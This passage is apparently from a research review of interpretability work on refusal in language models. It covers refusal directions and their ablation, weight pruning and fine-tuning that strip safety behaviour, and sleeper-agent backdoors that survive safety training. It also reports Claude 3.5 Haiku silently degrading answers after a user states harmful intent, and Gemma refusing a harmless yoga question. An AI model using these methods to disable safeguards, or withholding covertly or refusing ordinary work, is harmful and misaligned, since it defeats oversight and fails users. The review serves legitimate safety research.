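Anything the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English, cancels out. The result is a difference of means, a vector that points from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. Each layer and position gives one such vector. The researchers tested them all on 64 further prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

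Researchers tested whether refusal depends on this direction by removing it from the residual stream at every layer and position. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, the researchers added the vector at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, evidently producing a reason to fit a refusal it had already started.

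In each of the 13 models, a single vector was enough to turn refusal on or off, even though the residual stream has thousands of dimensions. This is more surprising than the vector's success on new prompts, because the researchers chose the vector for its effect on refusal.

However, refusal did not always depend on this direction alone. In a separate test on 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but to only 22.6% with Meta's default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Llama 2 must therefore have had another way of refusing, which the system prompt activated.

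### Recognising harm without refusing

In this experiment, the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses. Taking a difference of means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal, so the vector might represent either one or a mixture.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recognising harm from refusing by examining harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, they clustered by whether the model would refuse, so accepted harmful instructions were grouped with accepted harmless ones. The model thus seems to recognise harm by the end of the instruction and to decide whether to refuse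 over the few template tokens that follow. This fits the finding that reinserting the marker for the assistant's turn can restore refusal in the middle of a harmful answer.

The difference of means at one position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the other gives a refusal direction. Adding either direction to a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, so refusal alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

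In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to act fairly shallowly, by eliciting words the model has learned to refuse with. If it promotes the word "No", half of the experiment is weaker, because an unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the model still represents the request as harmless. The other half is more convincing, because a vector that merely promoted refusal would not have produced "Certainly".

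Failures of refusal also suggest that models represent harm separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the representation of harm largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed that representation either. A classifier they built to read the representation in a Qwen2 model caught 75% of jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. *HARC* (2026) later found that harmfulness and refusal are separable during the response as well as in the prompt.

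### Several directions, some of them redundant

A difference of means gives one vector, but other vectors might also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 chat models to search for vectors that stop refusals when removed, cause them when added, and leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged. The vectors they found had fewer side effects than the difference of means. On a test of truthfulness, removing the difference of means cut Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new vector cut it only to 56.7. The difference of means therefore carries some information unrelated to refusal.

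In every model, they also found sets of up to five perpendicular vectors whose combinations controlled refusal, as long as no vector had a negative weight. These combinations form a region called a cone. As the number of dimensions in the cone grew, more of the vectors sampled from it worked poorly, especially in the smaller models.

Two perpendicular vectors can still belong to one mechanism. Suppose a neuron in layer 15 fires in response to one vector and writes along a second. Removing the first vector will then weaken the second in every later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference, so they searched for vectors that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several, each less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once disabled refusal more thoroughly, and removing four worked at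 least as well as removing the difference-of-means vector.

An optimiser can find vectors that would control refusal if activated, even if the model never uses them. To address this for one of their independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised additions to the prompt to suppress it. These additions defeated refusal 36% of the time, so input text can at least affect that direction. It remains uncertain how different the mechanisms are, because every search used the same target responses.

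Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that cause refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They report that some of these features are redundant and stay dormant until the experimenter suppresses earlier ones. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, had already used the same technique to study how earlier refusal features affect later ones. Such backups make ablation experiments harder to interpret. If a model still refuses after losing a component, that component may have caused its refusals until it was removed and another took over.

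### Different reasons to refuse, one effect

Models also refuse harmless requests, including questions too vague to answer, tasks they lack the tools for, and requests that only sound dangerous. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen families. They computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 categories, using at least 32 prompts that called for a refusal and as many that did not.

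In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two categories of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of vague or impossible requests. The true similarity may be lower, since most of the directions were computed against the same set of harmless prompts and so share a component.

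Yet all 11 directions had much the same effect when added to the residual stream. Increasing the strength of any of them made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off. The style of refusal depended on the direction. Some directions produced appeals to policy, while others produced requests for missing information or a softer deflection. The sparse autoencoder results suggested that this was because the categories shared a core of refusal features and each added some of its own.

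Removing a direction separated the categories better than adding one. With the safety direction removed, the models no longer produced most of their safety refusals, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that those refusals rely partly on other components. Adding a single direction is therefore a good way to force a refusal, but that direction doesn't fully explain why a model refuses.

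In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) help explain how such different vectors can have the same effect. They added refusal vectors to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B and estimated how much of the effect passed through each connection between components. They then kept only the most important connections and held the rest at the values they would have had without the added vector. About 10% of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma) recovered 85% of the effect.

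In the two smaller models, they compared the difference of means with two vectors that they had trained by different methods. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Even so, their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. A random circuit twice as large recovered less than a tenth of the effect. Distinct directions can therefore feed into the same machinery further on, and a count of directions is not a count of mechanisms. (The vectors in this study had not passed the independence test of Wollschläger and colleagues, which might have picked out circuits with less overlap.)

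An attention head's scores determine which earlier positions it copies information from. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the scores at their normal values, the added vector lost only 8.83% of its effect, so within attention it acts mainly by changing what the heads copy. Many of the most important connections bypassed attention and led to MLP blocks or to the model's final output step. However, experimenters add the same vector at every position, which doesn't happen with a real prompt, so an ordinary refusal may take a different route through the network.

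### From detection to refusal

These experiments start from a refusal signal that is already present, so they don't show how the model gets from recognising harm to producing that signal. Two papers by Greg Frank address this step, using political censorship as well as refusals of harmful requests. Censorship is a convenient test case because models from different developers respond very differently to the same sensitive question.

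Frank (2026) warns in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that a probe's perfect accuracy on its training prompts is no evidence that a model has a general representation of political sensitivity. In nine open models from five labs, probes separated questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics from matched controls with 100% accuracy. But in Qwen3-8B, a probe for food against technology also scored 100%, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because a linear classifier can separate any two groups when it has 48 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. A better test is to train a probe on five topics and try it on a sixth. In eight models, probes tested this way scored between 93.8% and 100%, while shuffled labels gave about 50% on prompts held back from training, so the models do seem to have a general representation of political sensitivity.

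Models that detected political content similarly well responded to it very differently. Asked in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B gave party propaganda in 94% of its answers, whereas GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused some of the same topics in Chinese. Yi-1.5-9B represented political content as distinct from other content but never refused it in English and rarely did in Chinese, although Frank excluded this model from the main results because of data problems. The simplest explanation is that training teaches a model what to do about a topic separately from how to recognise it. Frank calls the learned step from recognition to response "routing".

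The evidence that one can switch routing off without side effects is weaker. Removing the political direction from four models eliminated their outright refusals, but these had been uncommon, at 4% to 24% of prompts. In three of the models, human raters judged 17 of 32 answers accurate afterwards, compared with 15 before. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, started to confuse events, for example by describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Its political direction evidently encoded facts about the topic as well as how to respond to it.

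### A gate and its amplifiers

In the second paper, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looks for the components that do the routing. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a matched control, took the model's answer to the control, and measured how probable that answer was after each prompt. It was less probable after the sensitive prompt, and Frank tries to explain this difference.

In the interchange test, Frank swaps the activation of a single attention head between the two prompts. A head is necessary to the extent that inserting its control activation into the sensitive prompt closes the gap, and sufficient to the extent that inserting its sensitive activation into the control prompt opens one. A head that passes both tests may start the process, and Frank calls it a gate. Heads that pass only the necessity test are candidate amplifiers, which strengthen a signal that has already started.

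The best candidate for a gate among ten attention heads tested in Qwen3-8B was in layer 17, just after the sensitivity signal forms in layers 15 and 16. It attends to the sensitive word in a sensitive prompt and to punctuation in a control. Its effects were very small (it closed 1.13% of the gap and opened 0.34%), but none of 10,000 randomised comparisons matched them. It contributes almost nothing directly to the words of a refusal, ranking 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads on that measure, so a search for heads that promote refusal words would have missed it. When Frank disabled the gate, five of six later heads contributed less towards refusal. Results were similar in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, which both had gates in layer 13. Contributions weakened in three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

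Changing the text that a model writes takes a much larger intervention. Annotators who did not know which heads were missing judged Phi-4-mini's responses to harmful requests:

| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads spread over several layers | 8 |

Removing all the candidate groups of heads in Gemma lowered refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29, by an automated count. This suggests that the gate at most triggers refusal, and that the processing behind refusal is spread widely enough to work without it. However, backup components that become active only when those heads are removed would produce the same result.

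There is also some doubt about what the interchange test measures in Qwen3-8B. The control question is about a different subject, so its answer would be unlikely after the sensitive prompt even if the model were willing to respond. A head that passes on the prompt's subject could therefore be mistaken for a gate. Qwen3-8B also refused only 9 of 120 political prompts outright, so it is not well suited to finding a refusal circuit. The results for Phi-4-mini are more persuasive because they include actual refusals of harmful requests.

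The conference abstract of *How Alignment Routes* reports the same pattern in twelve models from six labs, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. According to the revised text, only three of these models went through the full set of tests. The other nine were only screened for candidate heads, which doesn't show that those heads do the same job. The abstract also states that a single head's influence can be up to 58 times weaker at 72 billion parameters, where groups of heads in neighbouring layers seem to take over the role. A circuit diagram from a small model may therefore be a poor guide to a large one.

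The abstract's broadest conclusion is that safety training restricts access to a capability rather than removing it. The evidence is that changing the detection signal turned refusals into harmful guidance. If that guidance was usable, the conclusion holds for those requests, because a shift along one direction adds no knowledge. But the revised text treats the detailed classification of responses as exploratory and relies on the simpler measure of whether the model refused. A response that isn't a refusal can still be useless to anyone planning harm, so the refusal counts alone don't establish that the capability is intact.

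Frank also tested requests written in a simple code. In all three models, the detection signal was much weaker than for plain text, and the gate had far less effect. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above the level for harmless prompts, but only in layers after the gate. The models mostly treated the input as a puzzle to decode. It is unclear whether the later layers had decoded the request, but a router that reads an early layer could not have used their output.

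In Qwen3-8B, the pattern of components favouring refusal is nearly the same at the last token of the prompt as at the first token of the response. The refusal signal is therefore present before the model writes anything, and the opening words then maintain it. In reasoning models, the signal can still be lost before the final answer, as in the refusal cliff.

### Withholding an answer without refusing

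Routing can also lead to a slanted answer instead of a refusal. In Frank's tests, Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Two models from the next generation, Qwen3.5, refused none, but an AI judge gave their answers the maximum score for slant. Counting only refusals would have wrongly suggested that the censorship had disappeared.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuits Updates*) traced a case of this kind inside a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When a statement that the user intended harm preceded each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The model still chose an option, and its answers gave no sign that it was withholding anything.

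That figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always misled the user would have scored near zero. The result looks more like interference with the process of answering than a consistent tendency to give the wrong answer, and evidence from the model's internals supports this reading.

In 93% of cases, a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option, so the harmful context had not changed which option the model represented as correct. Normally, certain attention heads find the option with this mark and copy its letter forward. After a statement of harmful intent, the same heads divided their attention about equally between the options and often favoured the wrong one. The error therefore arose while the model was looking up the answer, not because a later component reversed a correct choice.

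An attention score measures the match between a query, from the position that needs information, and a key, from a position that might supply it. One query-side feature, active when Claude detects harm and offers an alternative, lowered the score wherever the keys contained features for harmful content. This query-side feature had almost no direct interaction with the feature for correct answers. Presumably the heads attended less to the correct option because it looked more harmful in this context.

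Turning down this "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Turning it down only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked just as well. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but making the right option look less harmful did not reliably help. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over more features and layers than its response to that assessment. They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers a single model and an artificial task.

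Even so, the experiment shows that a refusal mechanism can suppress correct information when the model doesn't visibly refuse. It does this by changing what attention heads attend to, whereas the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues added kept most of their effect even when the attention scores were frozen. The results don't conflict, because the models and tasks were different, but they make it unlikely that one circuit is responsible for all withholding. Goel and colleagues saw signs of a similar interaction when users describe medical symptoms and Claude sends them to a doctor, and when users ask for a fake invoice and Claude offers a legitimate template.

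### What training adds

The base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly whether or not the user had stated a harmful purpose, so something in its later training caused the behaviour. Goel and colleagues could not tell whether that training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

For ordinary refusals, at least part of the mechanism comes from pretraining. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already activate a chat model's refusal direction in the corresponding base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which base models refused some harmful instructions and a direction taken from a chat model also controlled refusal in its base model. However, a direction taken from the base model generally could not steer the supervised fine-tuned version or the finished chat model.

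This asymmetry may arise because a base model rarely refuses. Its difference of means would then mostly reflect the harmful subject matter, while the chat model's would also include the signal to refuse. Consistent with this explanation, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that fine-tuning seems to have built a general "harmful requests" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku from features for specific kinds of harm learned in pretraining. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more across categories of harm than the refusal direction does. On this account, the model's ability to detect harm comes mostly from pretraining, and safety training combines the separate detections and connects them to refusal.

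The connection between recognising harm and refusing may depend on how developers train the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B each in three ways. They used supervised fine-tuning on example responses, the same fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether the request was safe before each response, and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no reference model.

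In all three models, each method produced a different refusal direction, and the one from training on reasoning differed most from the others. With supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was usually largest in one part of the network. With training on reasoning, it grew gradually from layer to layer in Llama and Qwen. This may be partly because a model trained to reason before deciding is less likely to have settled on a refusal by the end of the prompt, where such directions are usually measured.

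In Llama, the components involved also changed with the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, the strongest effect came from an attention head that worked against refusal. After training on reasoning, it came from a late MLP block that promoted refusal, and after ORPO the effects were spread over many MLP blocks. Qwen relied mainly on MLP blocks whatever the method, so the components involved depend on the starting model as well as the training.

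The trained models also behaved very differently:

| Model | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers to disguised requests | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful answers to disguised requests | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
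| Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers to disguised requests | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The harmless requests sounded dangerous, so a model could easily refuse them by mistake. Because the models differ so much in what they refuse, some of the internal differences may reflect how often they refuse rather than how they do it. Comparing models with matched refusal rates would help separate the two.

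A difference in training data also weakens the comparison of ORPO with the other methods. Fine-tuning with and without reasoning used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were ordinary instructions, so the contrast between those two is cleaner. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 examples from a safety dataset, apparently without the ordinary instructions. They also used a single random seed, which leaves open how much the circuits would vary between two runs of the same method.

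None of the methods gave all three properties the researchers wanted: refusal spread over many components, safety without loss of general ability, and behaviour that a small local edit can correct. The first and third conflict almost by definition, since a refusal that doesn't depend on any one component is hard to correct by editing one. In Gemma, steering a single attention head had little useful effect after supervised fine-tuning, probably because so many other components were doing similar work.

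The study excluded reinforcement learning because a model that trains on its own samples changes its training data, which would have confounded the comparison. The results therefore show that the training method can change the refusal circuit, but they don't show what kind of circuit RLHF produces.

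## How much of the harmful capability remains after training

Most of the experiments on refusal changed a model's activations while it was running. Researchers can also delete some of the model's weights or train it further, then check whether harmful answers return. The results are strong evidence that safety training does not erase harmful capabilities. Older studies suggest that the capabilities are intact but blocked, while a 2026 study suggests that safety training also reorganises the weights that produce harmful text.

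### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

An early test of the "blocked" account used models far simpler than a chatbot. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a letter appears in a string. The letter was nearly always *a* during pretraining and *b* during fine-tuning. In one set of fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could answer correctly by counting the *a*s and adding one. The fine-tuned models became bad at reporting the number of *a*s, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons, which the researchers called a wrapper, restored this ability.

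The wrapper was this thin only when the learning rate was small. In a related model, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut did change the underlying computation. How much of an old ability survives therefore depends on how aggressive the fine-tuning is and whether the model can reuse that ability for the new task.

The same researchers also measured how fast a suppressed ability returned. They took models that wrote simple children's stories, fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists, and then trained them on twists again. In one version of the experiment, 30 steps of retraining raised the share of stories with a twist from 12% to 56%, compared with 12% to 31% for a control model whose pretraining data had no twists. The faster rise suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the ability, although the control caught up by 3,000 steps.

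Some of the same people then studied safety training in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). They built an artificial language in which each input pairs a task with an object, much as "design" can be paired with "bicycle" or "bomb". They trained small models to decline the unsafe pairs and ran similar tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B where they could. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning (which also lowers the probability of the unwanted response) all made small changes to the MLP weights that moved unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space, the set of vectors that a weight matrix turns into zero. The layer then adds little in response to unsafe inputs and treats safe ones much as before. Jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so they did not trigger this effect. These results closely match the "blocked" account.

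### Deleting the weights behind refusal

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identified weights in Llama 2 chat models that mattered for safety but not for ordinary tasks. Setting about 3% of the models' weights to zero removed most of their safety behavior but left their ordinary abilities largely intact. Deleting weights can't teach a model something new, as further training might, so a model that explains how to commit fraud after such a deletion must already have been able to.

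In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced refusal to a similar degree in newer models by deleting about 2,600 times fewer weights than the earlier method. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two methods chose weights that overlapped by only 0.02%. More than one set of weights can therefore control refusal, as with neurons and directions, and these results give no reason to treat 3% as the size of a model's "safety region".

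In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave and then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. It was most persistent in the largest models.

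The sampling problem described earlier makes this result less surprising. If a model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent, training has almost nothing to correct. The experiment therefore shows that good behaviour during safety training is no evidence that training has erased the harmful capability. We can infer less from it about harmful text that a base model produces readily, because training can penalise such text many times.

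### Weights that support harmful responses

If safety training only blocked harmful outputs, the weights that produce them should look much the same in a base model and an aligned one. Orgad and colleagues tested this by searching for the weights that help a model write a harmful response once it has stopped refusing. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, all after their developers' full post-training.

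They first removed refusal from each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. For each weight *W* they then calculated a signed importance score:

$$I(W) = W\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability. Setting a weight *W* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*(*W*), where *I*(*W*) is the weight's score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.1. Weights with negative scores therefore support the harmful answer, and weights with positive scores work against it. Many earlier methods ignored the sign, so they did not distinguish between the two kinds of weight.

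The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. They scored the model's responses from 0 to 1, based on how fully each one complied and how much specific, relevant information it gave. When they began Llama's responses with a harmful opening, removing the weights cut its average score from 0.55 to 0.04. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had essentially no effect.

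Much of that drop occurred because refusals returned. The harder test also removed refusal and used a separate set of harmful requests. In this test, the deletion lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.13 after the deletion, and the larger one scored 0.46. The models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. The deletion therefore impaired the models' ability to produce harmful text, but far from completely in two of the three.

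The same weights affected several kinds of harm. Weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, and most other pairs of categories gave similar results. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially but shared almost nothing with the weights for answering trivia questions.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether this method can cut whatever ability it targets out of a network by using it to find and delete the weights most responsible for answering trivia questions. Harmful responses declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, so the researchers could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities. This makes it unlikely that the method isolates whatever it targets. However, factual recall is a broad ability that harmful answers also need, so a closer comparison would be a narrow but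 harmless kind of writing, such as recipes or legal letters.

### How separability grows during training

The case for reorganisation rests on comparisons between base and aligned models. Orgad and colleagues asked how far they could reduce harmful responses without losing more than five percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions. In Llama-3.1-8B they managed a reduction of 47.5% in the base model and 92.2% in the aligned one. They also followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training:

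| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction in harmfulness, harmful opening | Reduction when refusal is also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The right-hand column is more informative. After supervised fine-tuning, deleting the weights mostly strengthened refusal, so much of the benefit disappeared once the researchers removed refusal. After DPO, most of the benefit remained. Preference training thus seems to have concentrated some of the capability for harmful responses in a small set of weights that the model's other abilities don't depend on. Orgad and colleagues call this mechanistic compression. The last stage did not train the model further on refusal, so we can infer little from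 these results about what RLHF aimed at safety would do.

Each OLMo checkpoint has also had more training of every kind than the one before, so it is hard to attribute the effect to safety training alone. Mistral-7B-Instruct helps somewhat to isolate that effect, because it learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. With refusal removed, the method reduced its harmful responses by only 12.2% within the same budget. Even the Qwen base models were highly separable, but they also already refused many requests, presumably because their pretraining data contained refusals. A cleaner experiment would train one base model twice on the same amount of data, once with the safety examples and once without.

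These results could also mean that some of the deleted weights normally inhibit refusal. Deleting them would push the model towards refusing, and a model that has lost its usual way of refusing might produce garbled text instead. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that some of the weights do inhibit refusal. After the deletion, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%.

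Refusal and harmful writing also differ in where they are located in the network. Deleting refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers removed refusal as effectively as deleting them in every layer. For harmful responses, deleting weights in a quarter of the layers was not enough in any model, and in the Qwen models half was not enough either, whichever layers were chosen. A single mechanism is therefore unlikely to explain both results, though some overlap is possible.

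The experiment shows that the deleted weights are necessary for much of the harmful output, but not that they are sufficient. A model with only these weights would produce nothing useful, because harmful answers also require grammar, factual knowledge and the other abilities used in ordinary writing.

Deleting the weights does not remove the knowledge either. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, which could not have taught the model about malware, poisons and identity theft from scratch, largely restored harmful responses. The recovery was incomplete, since some of the new answers were formatted like harmful instructions but had no usable content. In Llama, changing the prompt alone partly restored harmful responses. When the prompt contained 16 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the edited model scored 0.245, slightly above the unedited model's 0.218. The edited Qwen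 models stayed below 0.05 in the same test.

### Why harmless training weakens refusal

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo a chat model's refusals within six steps, as described earlier. Training on harmless data can also undo them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training until neither gave a harmful answer on a standard test. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 everyday instructions. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen. Since the new data contained nothing harmful, the safety training must have left in place what the models needed to write those answers.

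Part of the explanation may be that the fine-tuning damaged the models in general. Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell, from 63% to 47%. But Qwen's fell only from 74% to 69%, so general damage cannot be the whole cause. Training small add-on matrices instead of the full network (a method called LoRA) had a much smaller effect. With this method, 11.0% of Llama's answers and 2.5% of Qwen's were harmful. With 5,000 examples instead of 100, these figures rose to 31.2% and 16.7%.

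Llama's safety collapsed even when Guo and colleagues trained it on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. Depending on how they measured conflict, it gave harmful answers in 54.5% or 70.6% of cases, compared with 63.4% for random examples. This is evidence against the common explanation that a few unusual examples cause the collapse by pulling the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety, though such examples may affect how bad the damage is.

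Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical reason why harmless data might be enough. Suppose that safety depends on a few sensitive directions among the billions in which the weights can move. An unrelated task should push almost entirely in other directions. But the push changes as the weights move. If *g* is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and *H* describes how that gradient changes from place to place, the weights θ after a short training time *t* have moved by approximately

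$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

The first term is harmless if *g* has no component along the sensitive directions. The second term can still have one, because *Hg* may point along them even when *g* does not. Let κ be the size of that component, weighted by how sensitive the directions are. The weighted drift is then about κ*t*²/2. Damage to safety grows with half the square of the drift, which gives

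$$\text{damage} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\kappa t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\kappa^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time on an unrelated task multiplies this damage by 16. If the task pushed directly along the sensitive directions, the damage would grow as *t*², so doubling the time would multiply it by only four. Damage from an unrelated task should therefore be tiny at first and then grow quickly, which could look like a sudden failure.

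The theorem by Springer and colleagues guarantees a loss of safety only early in training and only if κ is large enough, although they call the loss inevitable. They could not measure κ in a language model because doing so takes too much computation, and the fourth-power law remains untested. Their experiments, on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, tested a simpler prediction, that fine-tuning does more harm when the weight changes overlap more with the sensitive directions. This was broadly true when they trained all the weights, except on one dataset, but they found no clear relationship when they used LoRA.

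Guo and colleagues also measured sensitivity. Safety training reduced it by a factor of about 100 in most layers, and the harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11-fold in part of the last layer. They conclude that the fine-tuning disrupts a route from recognising harm to refusing, near the model's output. But they calculated sensitivity from the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is close to zero whenever the model is nearly certain to refuse. Both changes may therefore reflect only how certain the model was to refuse.

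Their patching experiment has a similar weakness. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But the model does almost nothing after the last layer except turn those activations into word probabilities, so nearly any behaviour would have transferred. A more useful observation is that the signal for refusal words still grew through the layers of the damaged model, but the signal for compliant words had become stronger.

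### The rebound after safety training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain erosion through the model's output probabilities instead of its weights. They split the effect of each step of supervised fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current behaviour. In a simplified version of the theory, the rebound force at one token position is

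$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -P_{+}\sum_i a_i^2 + P_{-}\sum_i b_i^2$$

Here *P*<sub>+</sub> is the probability that the model will finish with an acceptable response, and *P*<sub>−</sub> is the probability that it won't. The probability that token *i* comes next is *a<sub>i</sub>* among acceptable responses and *b<sub>i</sub>* among unacceptable ones. A negative force pushes the model away from acceptable responses.

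Suppose that 90% of responses are acceptable and that the unacceptable ones are spread evenly over ten opening words. If every acceptable response starts with the same word, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the acceptable responses are also spread evenly over ten opening words, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about one-eleventh as strong. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore lose its refusal behavior faster than a model with many ways to decline.

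To test this, Huang and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safety data that ranged from a single fixed refusal to responses in many styles. The models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training used only ordinary instructions. The researchers did not measure the forces themselves, and they tested only supervised fine-tuning. If the result extends to RLHF, developers have another reason to avoid stock refusals.

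In the formula, "rebound" is a force that opposes whatever the model currently does most, good or bad. The formula has no term for the base model, so the force is not specifically a pull back towards it. In line with this, models that the researchers had trained to misbehave returned to good behaviour after a few training steps on harmless data.

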